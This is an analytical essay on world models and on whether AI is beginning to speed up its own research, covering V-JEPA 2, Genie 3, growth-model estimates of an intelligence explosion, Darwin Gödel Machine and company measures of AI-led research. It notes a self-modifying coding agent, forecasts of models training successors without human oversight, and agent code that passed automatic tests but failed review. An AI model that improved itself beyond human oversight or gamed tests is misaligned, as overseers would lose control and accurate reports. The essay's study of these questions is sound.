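Dreamer 4 learns to reconstruct its visual input. LeCun thinks this wastes effort, since much of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the exact position of every blade of grass in a field. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns a video into features, which are lists of numbers. During training, part of the video is hidden, and a second network predicts the features of the hidden part rather than its pixels.

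Training could lead the encoder to produce the same numbers for every video, which would make the predictions perfect but useless. To prevent this, the researchers take the correct answers from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training cannot directly adjust to make those answers easier to predict.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a system on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and used less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, with the arm's recorded movements, to train a transition model on top of it. To give the robot a task, they show it a photograph of the desired result. The planner looks for the actions that minimise

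E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

- a is a candidate sequence of arm movements.
- s is the arm's current position, and z holds the features of the current camera image.
- P(a; s, z) is the transition model's prediction of the features after those movements.
- z_goal holds the features of the goal photograph.
- The bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences.

The planner tries 800 candidates, keeps the best ones, draws new candidates similar to them, and repeats this ten times. The arm then carries out the first movement, and the planner starts again from a new camera image.

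Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which learns to copy demonstrations.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The advantage over Octo is large, but the exact figures are imprecise because each laboratory ran only ten trials per task. A robot must grasp a box before it can place it, so it is odd that the success rate was 65 percent for placing and only 25 percent for grasping. Extra help with placing may explain part of this difference. The researchers supplied photographs of the object in the gripper and near its destination as well as of the final result, so people did the long-range planning. They also tried several camera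 positions by hand until they found one that worked.

The best evidence for LeCun's idea is a comparison of V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per movement and never managed to pick up and place an object. Planning with V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per movement while considering ten times as many candidates.

A newer version, V-JEPA 2.1, appeared in 2026 and improves the features that represent a scene's details and interactions, according to *Orca* (2026). *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) identifies a more basic problem with JEPA models that learn to predict the features of a single next frame. A photograph of a ball shows where the ball is but not how fast it is moving, so no encoder can recover the speed from it. V-JEPA 2's robot version seems to have this problem because it encodes each frame separately. Its transition model can infer speed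 from earlier frames, but a goal photograph cannot specify a target speed. This would be a serious limitation for throwing a cup, though hardly for putting one down. As a remedy, *Frozen in a Frame* separates features for position from features for motion, and reports that this also improves planning.

### Genie: a world without a planner

Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, announced that Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that a person can explore, running at 24 frames a second and staying consistent for a few minutes. The model generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, as TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) explains. It is therefore a transition model whose states are pictures, and the user does the planning.

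DeepMind intends Genie mainly for other AI agents. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated* reports that the company has always presented the Genie line as a way to train them. This resembles Dreamer's imagined practice, but with an almost unlimited supply of different worlds.

Hafner and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, say that models like Genie 3 learn from diverse real video and games, but still struggle with the precise physics of objects and often need many processors to run one scene. They could not test Genie 3 on their Minecraft tasks because it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button.

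Google opened Genie to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). *World Model News* (Starling Lab, 2026) describes giving it a photograph of migrant workers that Dorothea Lange took in the 1930s. The user could walk into the picture, turn round and see a detailed scene behind the camera that Genie had invented. An invented scene may be good enough for training an agent that has to cope with many different places, but it is no use to a robot that needs to know what is actually behind it.

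### Whether language models contain world models

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that in a language model the policy and the world model are the same network. Researchers disagree about whether predicting text requires that network to learn how the things described in the text behave.

The classic experiments used Othello, a game in which two players place pieces on a 64-square board and flip each other's pieces. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the next move from lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They then trained a small additional network, called a probe, which successfully worked out the position of the pieces from the first network's internal numbers. When the researchers changed those numbers to represent a different position, the first network's predicted moves changed to suit it. Neel Nanda and colleagues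 found in 2023 that a probe's success depended on whether researchers described each piece by its colour or by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was.

These results were important because they showed that a network can form an internal representation of something it was never shown. But a world model in the stricter sense must predict what follows from an action, as well as represent the current state of the board. A probe can also find information that the network hardly uses.

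Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore tested what a network does with its knowledge when it has to learn something new. They trained one on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) above 0.9999. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, but Isaac Newton explained them with a law that applies far more widely:

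F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

The force F is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had learned this, it should have been easy to teach it to predict forces. The researchers gave it some examples of the correct forces and used software to find the formula that best fitted its answers. One sample of solar systems gave F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Four other samples gave four different nonsensical formulas. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

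Their Othello results suggest that the networks had instead learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all their training had rewarded. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often misplaced pieces, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as those on the right one.

This is strong evidence that accurate prediction does not prove understanding, but weaker evidence that the networks had learned nothing general. In another of the paper's tests, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Othello moves correctly identified which colour had more pieces 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for an identical network without that training.

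The orbit network was also small and was trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues briefly tested three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten of the 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The models' training text certainly included Newton's law, so the failure was in applying it to unlabelled numbers. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are old by the standards of late 2026.

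### The theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reliably achieve enough multi-step goals must contain a transition model of its environment, however its developers trained it.

Suppose someone asks the cup-pushing robot to choose between two goals. The first is that more than 20 of its next 50 hard pushes put the cup on the mark, and the second is that 20 or fewer do. A competent robot picks the first because it is much more likely. As the threshold rises from 20, the robot switches to the second goal at around 35, and 35 out of 50 is 0.7, the probability in its transition model. An observer can therefore work out the model from the robot's choices without looking inside the robot.

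The theorem limits how far such an estimate can be from the truth:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability of a transition, P̂ is the estimate, n is the longest chain of sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.04, the estimate can be off by at most 0.33 when n is 5, 0.09 when n is 50 and 0.03 when n is 500. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore contain a more accurate model.

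The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no change is permanent. It also assumes that the agent sees everything relevant and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions and shows that less capable agents also contain a model. The result doesn't apply to agents that consider only the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can perform its task perfectly and reveal nothing about how the world works.

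They also tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

The result is consistent with Vafa and colleagues' finding, because their orbit network only continued sequences and did not pursue a goal. The theorem proves that an agent contains the information in a world model, but not that it uses this information to plan. For language models, the main limit is that the theorem covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. A model that reliably completes long programming tasks must encode a good deal about how software responds to changes, but it could still encode very little about physical objects such as cups.

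### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company built around world models, which raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026). So he has a large stake in this argument, as his opponents do. He accepts that language models are useful and that there is a market for them, as he told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, but he thinks they will not lead to human-level intelligence. His argument has four parts:

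- Language is easy to predict compared with the physical world, which is why language models can pass the bar exam and write code (Fortune (2026) reports this from Davos).
- Physical signals are noisy and continuous. Language models are "completely useless" for them, he said in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), which is why there are no household robots.
- Text contains too little information. A four-year-old has taken in as much data through sight as the largest language model has through text, he argues in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*.
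- Intelligent action requires planning, and planning requires a model that predicts the consequences of actions.

The argument based on the amount of data is the weakest. A four-year-old has been awake for perhaps 17,500 hours. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than fifty times as many hours of video and still failed to grasp a box three times out of four. Children touch, drop and throw things as well as watch them, so the kind of experience probably matters more than the amount.

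LeCun is right that planning needs a model of consequences, but results from 2026 suggest that language models have one. Astra finished nearly all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, which it probably could not have done without predicting the results of its moves. Language models also helped produce new mathematical proofs that year. But grids, computer files and proofs all consist of discrete symbols, so these successes don't address his point about physical signals.

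"Completely useless" is an exaggeration. Hafner and colleagues trained Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images, to play Minecraft from the screen, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of episodes. However, when they trained agents by imitation alone, those built on Dreamer 4's video-prediction network did better than those built on Gemma 3, although Gemma 3 had learned from far more data. This supports LeCun's view that a system can learn something about acting from predicting video that it can't learn from text, though Dreamer 4's video came from Minecraft itself.

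The lack of household robots is good evidence that present language models are not enough, but world models have not produced such robots either. Engineers may be able to combine the two. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined system set records among models of its size on several video question-answering tests. LeCun has a good case that text alone will not produce human-level skill in the physical world. His case that work on language models is a dead end is much weaker, since a system that succeeds may well include a language model.

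Hassabis also considers world models necessary, for the two reasons he gave Albergotti. The first, that AGI must understand the physical world, follows from his demanding standard for AGI, but it applies less to Amodei's "powerful AI", which could do its work through a computer. The second, about planning in images, may be right about people, but planning with Cosmos was slow and unsuccessful, which suggests that a robot should not plan by generating full video of its future. Neither reason gives much support to the hope that the lack of a physical world model will delay self-improvement, because most AI research also takes place at a computer.

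## How recursive self-improvement is supposed to work

Economists and forecasters have written equations for the size of each improvement and the time it would take, both of which Good's argument left open. In these equations, AI gets better at research while the remaining research gets harder, and the outcome depends on which happens faster.

### What AI would improve, and how much of the work it would do

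When people talk about AI improving itself, they usually mean that a model helps a company to improve one of four things:

- The harness around the model. Programmers can sometimes change it in hours, and the change takes effect at once.
- The training data. A model can write practice problems, mark the answers and filter out poor text.
- The training methods, such as the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts its numbers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1 percent.
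- The chips. A model can help to design them, but a factory still has to make them.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count everything except the chips as software. They ask what would happen if AI improved only the software, using chips a company already owned. This is potentially the fastest kind of self-improvement because it doesn't have to wait for a factory. But a new training method usually requires a new training run, which can take months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore includes this delay in its model, along with the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of research.

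People also use "recursive self-improvement" for different degrees of autonomy. Willison defines it on his blog as "when AI systems help train their successors", which allows people to do most of the work. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic mean a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. A company could truthfully announce recursive self-improvement in Willison's sense, and many readers would think it meant full automation.

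Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" because its loosest sense would cover almost any technology. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without more staff or more chips, and call this "self-sustaining acceleration". They don't call it an "intelligence explosion", as most people would, because they reserve that term for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time. Replacing all of a company's researchers with AI would not guarantee acceleration, because progress could still slow down once the easy ideas had been found.

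### The growth model

Let A be the efficiency of a company's AI software. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much useful work. A standard model of technological progress, applied to AI, is

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

- R is research effort.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
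- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.
- k is a constant that sets the overall speed.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire them. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises as A rises if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows down.

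Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes four months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

| Months needed (rounded) | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Second | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Third | 5.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Fourth | 6.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Fifth | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| **All five** | **27** | **20** | **15.5** |

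After five doublings, the software is 32 times as efficient in each case. The times taken differ by less than a year, but the gap keeps growing with further doublings. At r = 1.2 the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into about 31 months. Real software cannot become infinitely efficient, so r must eventually fall below 1, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

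The result also depends on β. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) also gives a middle estimate of 1.2 for r, but its values for λ and β are much smaller than those in this example, partly because its model allows for a shortage of compute. With those values, five doublings starting from four months would take almost 19 months, only slightly less than the 20 months at r = 1. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1, but not necessarily by much.

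### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled 1.4 times while effort doubled once, r was 1.4.

Eth and Davidson estimated that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This was a compromise between estimates of eight months for training and about four months for the cost of running a model, though the second figure also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which implies that r is above 1.

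Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate for computer vision by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and adjusted it in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Better fine-tuning, prompting and harnesses | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
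| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse over time | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The step from 1.4 to 2.8 is especially important. Davidson and Houlden multiplied by 2, while small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5. If they had used 1.7 and left everything else the same, r would have been about 1.0, which is the threshold.

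Their estimate of r is imprecise, ranging from 0.4 to 3.6, with a probability of about 60 percent that it is above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their range also includes values above and below 1. They say the available measures of research effort and progress are both very imperfect. On this evidence, an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, but nobody can say with any confidence that it would happen.

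Davidson and Houlden nevertheless give a probability of about 60 percent that AI would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about 20 percent that it would produce more than ten. The first forecast depends less on r than one might expect, because replacing researchers with AI would itself speed up progress. They imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and their middle estimate is that software progress would immediately become eight times as fast. They also assume that software accounts for half of all AI progress. So if r were exactly 1 and the new pace held for a year, the company would make eight years of software progress, equivalent to four years of progress overall. Someone who rejects the first forecast because they doubt that r exceeds 1 would also have to explain why the initial speedup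 would be smaller.

But the evidence for the jump is weak. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that half the inputs to this estimate came from asking five lab employees to guess, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. Davidson and Houlden would probably accept much of this criticism, since they call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

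### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to run experiments that test their ideas. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might spend their time waiting to test something.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages. When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, so researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by designing them better or running smaller ones. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers achieve less and less without extra experiments. At σ = 0, a company needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs drivers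 and lorries.

Whitfill and Wu worked out what this means for an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the one from the growth model, that λ must exceed β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's share of research, so the condition is harder to meet. Davidson and Houlden assume this case, and their r of 1.2 already allows for it.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any help from AI.

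They then tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives σ = 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

But researchers may have to test an idea at close to full size to learn whether it works in the largest models, and those models kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, based on the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run instead of its raw compute. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages even as compute got cheaper. The second estimate was σ = −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make compute an almost absolute bottleneck.

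There is a good argument for preferring the second estimate. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models should have made no difference, but it reversed the result. The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but an estimate of 0.89 makes labour and compute complements.

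However, the second estimate rests on particularly poor data. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the compute used for training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that the estimate could be badly wrong. The evidence is too weak to rely on either figure.

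Eth and Davidson think AI could get around the bottleneck, because better algorithms also make experiments need less computing power. This allows more experiments of a fixed size, but not more at the size of the best models, because the same algorithms effectively make those models larger too. The disagreement therefore depends on how well researchers can predict the behaviour of a large model from a small one. If a test at a thousandth of the size is usually reliable, a company can make a lot of progress with the chips it has.

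Training may be a separate bottleneck. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, indicates that many algorithmic improvements have helped mainly in very large training runs. Without more chips to train larger models, AI researchers might invent better algorithms that the company could not use. However, AI researchers with fixed hardware would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs, which human researchers had little reason to do while their employers kept buying more chips.

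### A threshold that companies could measure

Tom Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Whitfill and Wu are among his eight co-authors. Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid the dispute over σ by asking how much a better model helps to improve the next one. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

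They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 has typically added about 6.5 points to a model's ECI, and they assume that greater efficiency has the same effect as more compute.
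- The effect of capability on research is almost unknown, so they calculated how large it would need to be. Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. To pass the threshold, the company's research would have to become 15 percent more productive when its staff switched from 4.7 to 4.8.

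For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when any productivity gain was still hard to detect. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, so the true figure may be lower still.

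They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger and could pass the threshold soon. This is a reasonable reading of their numbers, but the conclusion could easily change with different estimates. They list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so total research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold.

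Even if the calculation is right, 9 percent is an average over more than a year. The latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did, because a coding agent becomes much more useful once it can finish a job without help. Companies could settle much of this by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice as much of either.

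An acceleration might also be narrow or brief. AI is likely to improve most quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as making a program run faster. Some of these tasks have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can only become twice as efficient. A company's progress might then speed up until the remaining work needs a skill its models lack. However, revenue from more capable models could keep progress going by paying for more chips. That process is slower than a software explosion, but it doesn't require r to exceed 1.

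### Objections from Chollet, Thorstad and Lambert

Chollet, whose work on measuring intelligence is the basis of the ARC tests, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his main evidence: billions of human brains have existed, and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. In the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that the environment, rather than the brain, currently limits human intelligence, and that most of this intelligence is stored in civilisation.

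The argument about brains is weak because it concerns people working alone. No one person has designed a modern airliner, but large groups of engineers have. A company that automated its research would also use a large group, made up of many copies of a model that had learned from much of what civilisation has written down. Chollet's point about surroundings is much stronger. An AI researcher's surroundings include the chips available for experiments, so if σ is close to zero, greater intelligence will not help much. An explosion would then need more hardware, but that would not make it impossible.

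The philosopher David Thorstad argues more modestly, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), that people who expect self-improving AI to become vastly more intelligent than humans have not justified their assumptions about growth. He criticizes Nick Bostrom, who wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a great deal of skilled design effort would go into improving AI and produce large gains. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Thorstad replies that many of Bostrom's examples describe rapid improvement without giving evidence that it will happen, and that others restate the conclusion.

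The best answer to Thorstad is that researchers have since tried to measure the growth he says others assumed. Their estimates are the right kind of evidence, but a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6 is too wide to meet his demand for evidence, and anyone who is certain of an explosion still has no good reply to him. His argument is weaker against smaller claims. For example, AI could make three years of progress in one year and then slow down, which would matter a great deal even if it didn't make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

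Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that models already help to improve their successors, but he expects much of the benefit to be lost. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 post on Interconnects, he predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. One reason is that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers have to make many ideas work together. He estimates that in the later stages of training, over 90 percent of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

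Another reason is that adding agents helps less and less. Copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas, and someone has to decide what they should all do. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can be divided among n workers. If agents can do 90 percent of a project and a person must do the rest, 30 agents make it 7.7 times as fast and 300 agents make it 9.7 times as fast. No number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast. METR found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

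A reader of Interconnects asked whether this friction is permanent or only today's bottleneck. If better models reduced the human share of the project from 10 percent to 1 percent, the maximum speed-up would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of improvement in a growth model. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Lambert's argument is strong if future models are mainly more efficient versions of present ones, and much weaker if they also learn to choose research problems well. He doubts that they soon will, because he regards intuition and the ability to manage complexity as the main skills of top researchers.

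His remaining reason is political. AI companies spend billions of dollars on compute, and he thinks their leaders are unlikely to let models decide on their own how to use it. He considers this a minor source of delay, but it could outlast the technical ones, because a company can keep people in charge of its chips no matter how capable its models become.

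## How far AI is already speeding up AI research

A loop in which AI rewrites itself already runs on a small scale. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Godel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own program. They named it after the Gödel machine, a theoretical proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a system that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build one until powerful language-model agents appeared. Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof. Their system makes a change and then tests whether it helped:

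1. The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one simple agent.
2. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores have a better chance, but weaker ones keep some chance too.
3. The parent modifies its own code to produce a child, for example by writing itself a better tool for editing files.
4. The system tests the child on programming problems. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

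The archive keeps lower-scoring agents because a change that lowers the score today may make a better change possible later. On SWE-bench, a test in which an agent fixes reported bugs in real software, the score rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Versions without self-modification or without the archive did clearly worse.

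Coding is unusually well suited to a self-improvement loop. An agent's program is itself code, so an agent that gets better at fixing software should also get better at modifying itself. Getting better at Go did not make AlphaGo Zero any better at modifying its own program.

But the language model underneath never changes, so all the gains come from the harness. People picked the tests, and the agent can't edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues leave that to future work. Once changes to the harness stop helping, someone has to supply a better model before the agent can improve further.

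Other systems loosen some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of research, evaluates an agent by all its descendants, since the agent with the best score may not produce the best descendants. These systems are still a long way from training a new frontier model, which takes a company's chips and months of work. Measuring how much AI contributes to that work requires evidence from inside the companies.

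### What the companies count

Anthropic has published the most on this. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code is code accepted into the company's shared codebase, so the figure excludes drafts that engineers threw away. The paper also reports that the average engineer was shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In December, Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic policy executive, dated the 80 percent figure to the end of 2025 instead (Rediff, *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement*, 2026). The difference hardly matters, because the share of code Claude writes is weak evidence of who decides what the code is for.

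Anthropic's other measure addresses that question more directly. In September, the company proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that labs report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the labs divide their compute. By Anthropic's own count, Claude "led" less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate which work belonged in this category.

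The rise is very steep, and several people have extrapolated from it. Sellitto, who puts the figure for March at 3 percent, said that models might train the next generation without human oversight "as early as next year" if nobody intervened. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to be leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

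These extrapolations are weak because they rely on a handful of early points. If the share had kept growing at the rate it did from March to August, it would have passed 100 percent before the end of 2026, which is impossible. Growth has to slow down, but there is too little data to predict whether it will do so at 40 percent or at 95. The share can also rise without people doing any less. If agents make a certain kind of experiment almost effortless, a company will run many more of them, and the total will grow along with the share that Claude leads.

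OpenAI reported a milestone instead of a percentage. In *Research acceleration*, a post of September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. The company did the measuring itself. The news site Help Net Security pointed out that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that ran for four to eight hours. "Intern" therefore seems a fair word for it. OpenAI's next target, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend), is set for March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

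### Why code counts and self-reports run high

Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day. She then gets an AI agent, which adds 400 lines of tests, charts and throwaway scripts that she would never have bothered to write. AI now produces 80 percent of her code and her output is five times as large, but she still writes her 100 lines, so her gain is only the value of the extra code.

A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code. That guess may now be too low, since agents can finish whole tasks, but his reasoning still holds.

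As AI writes more code, people have more code to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, under which the steps that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole process can go. A company in this position can write eight times as much code and still speed up the improvement of its models by much less.

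People's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be wrong. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* describes a randomised trial in which software developers took 19 percent longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools were making them faster. METR also ran an agent on a few of the same tasks, and the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. The tools dated from early 2025, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the trial still shows that developers can mistake a slowdown for a speed-up.

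Self-reports can also be falsely reassuring. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) found this evidence weak because of the small sample, the way Anthropic had framed the questions and the difficulty of getting well-judged answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests.

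Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's statement that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40x. The Redwood author thought this far too high, and guessed that progress would double if AI had the same effect as making every employee work about five times as fast. Because these estimates differ so much, even an accurate survey of productivity would leave the size of the overall speed-up uncertain.

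### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Most of this evidence comes from companies that choose what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls the evidence on automated AI research "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases". METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best attempt so far to improve on this evidence.

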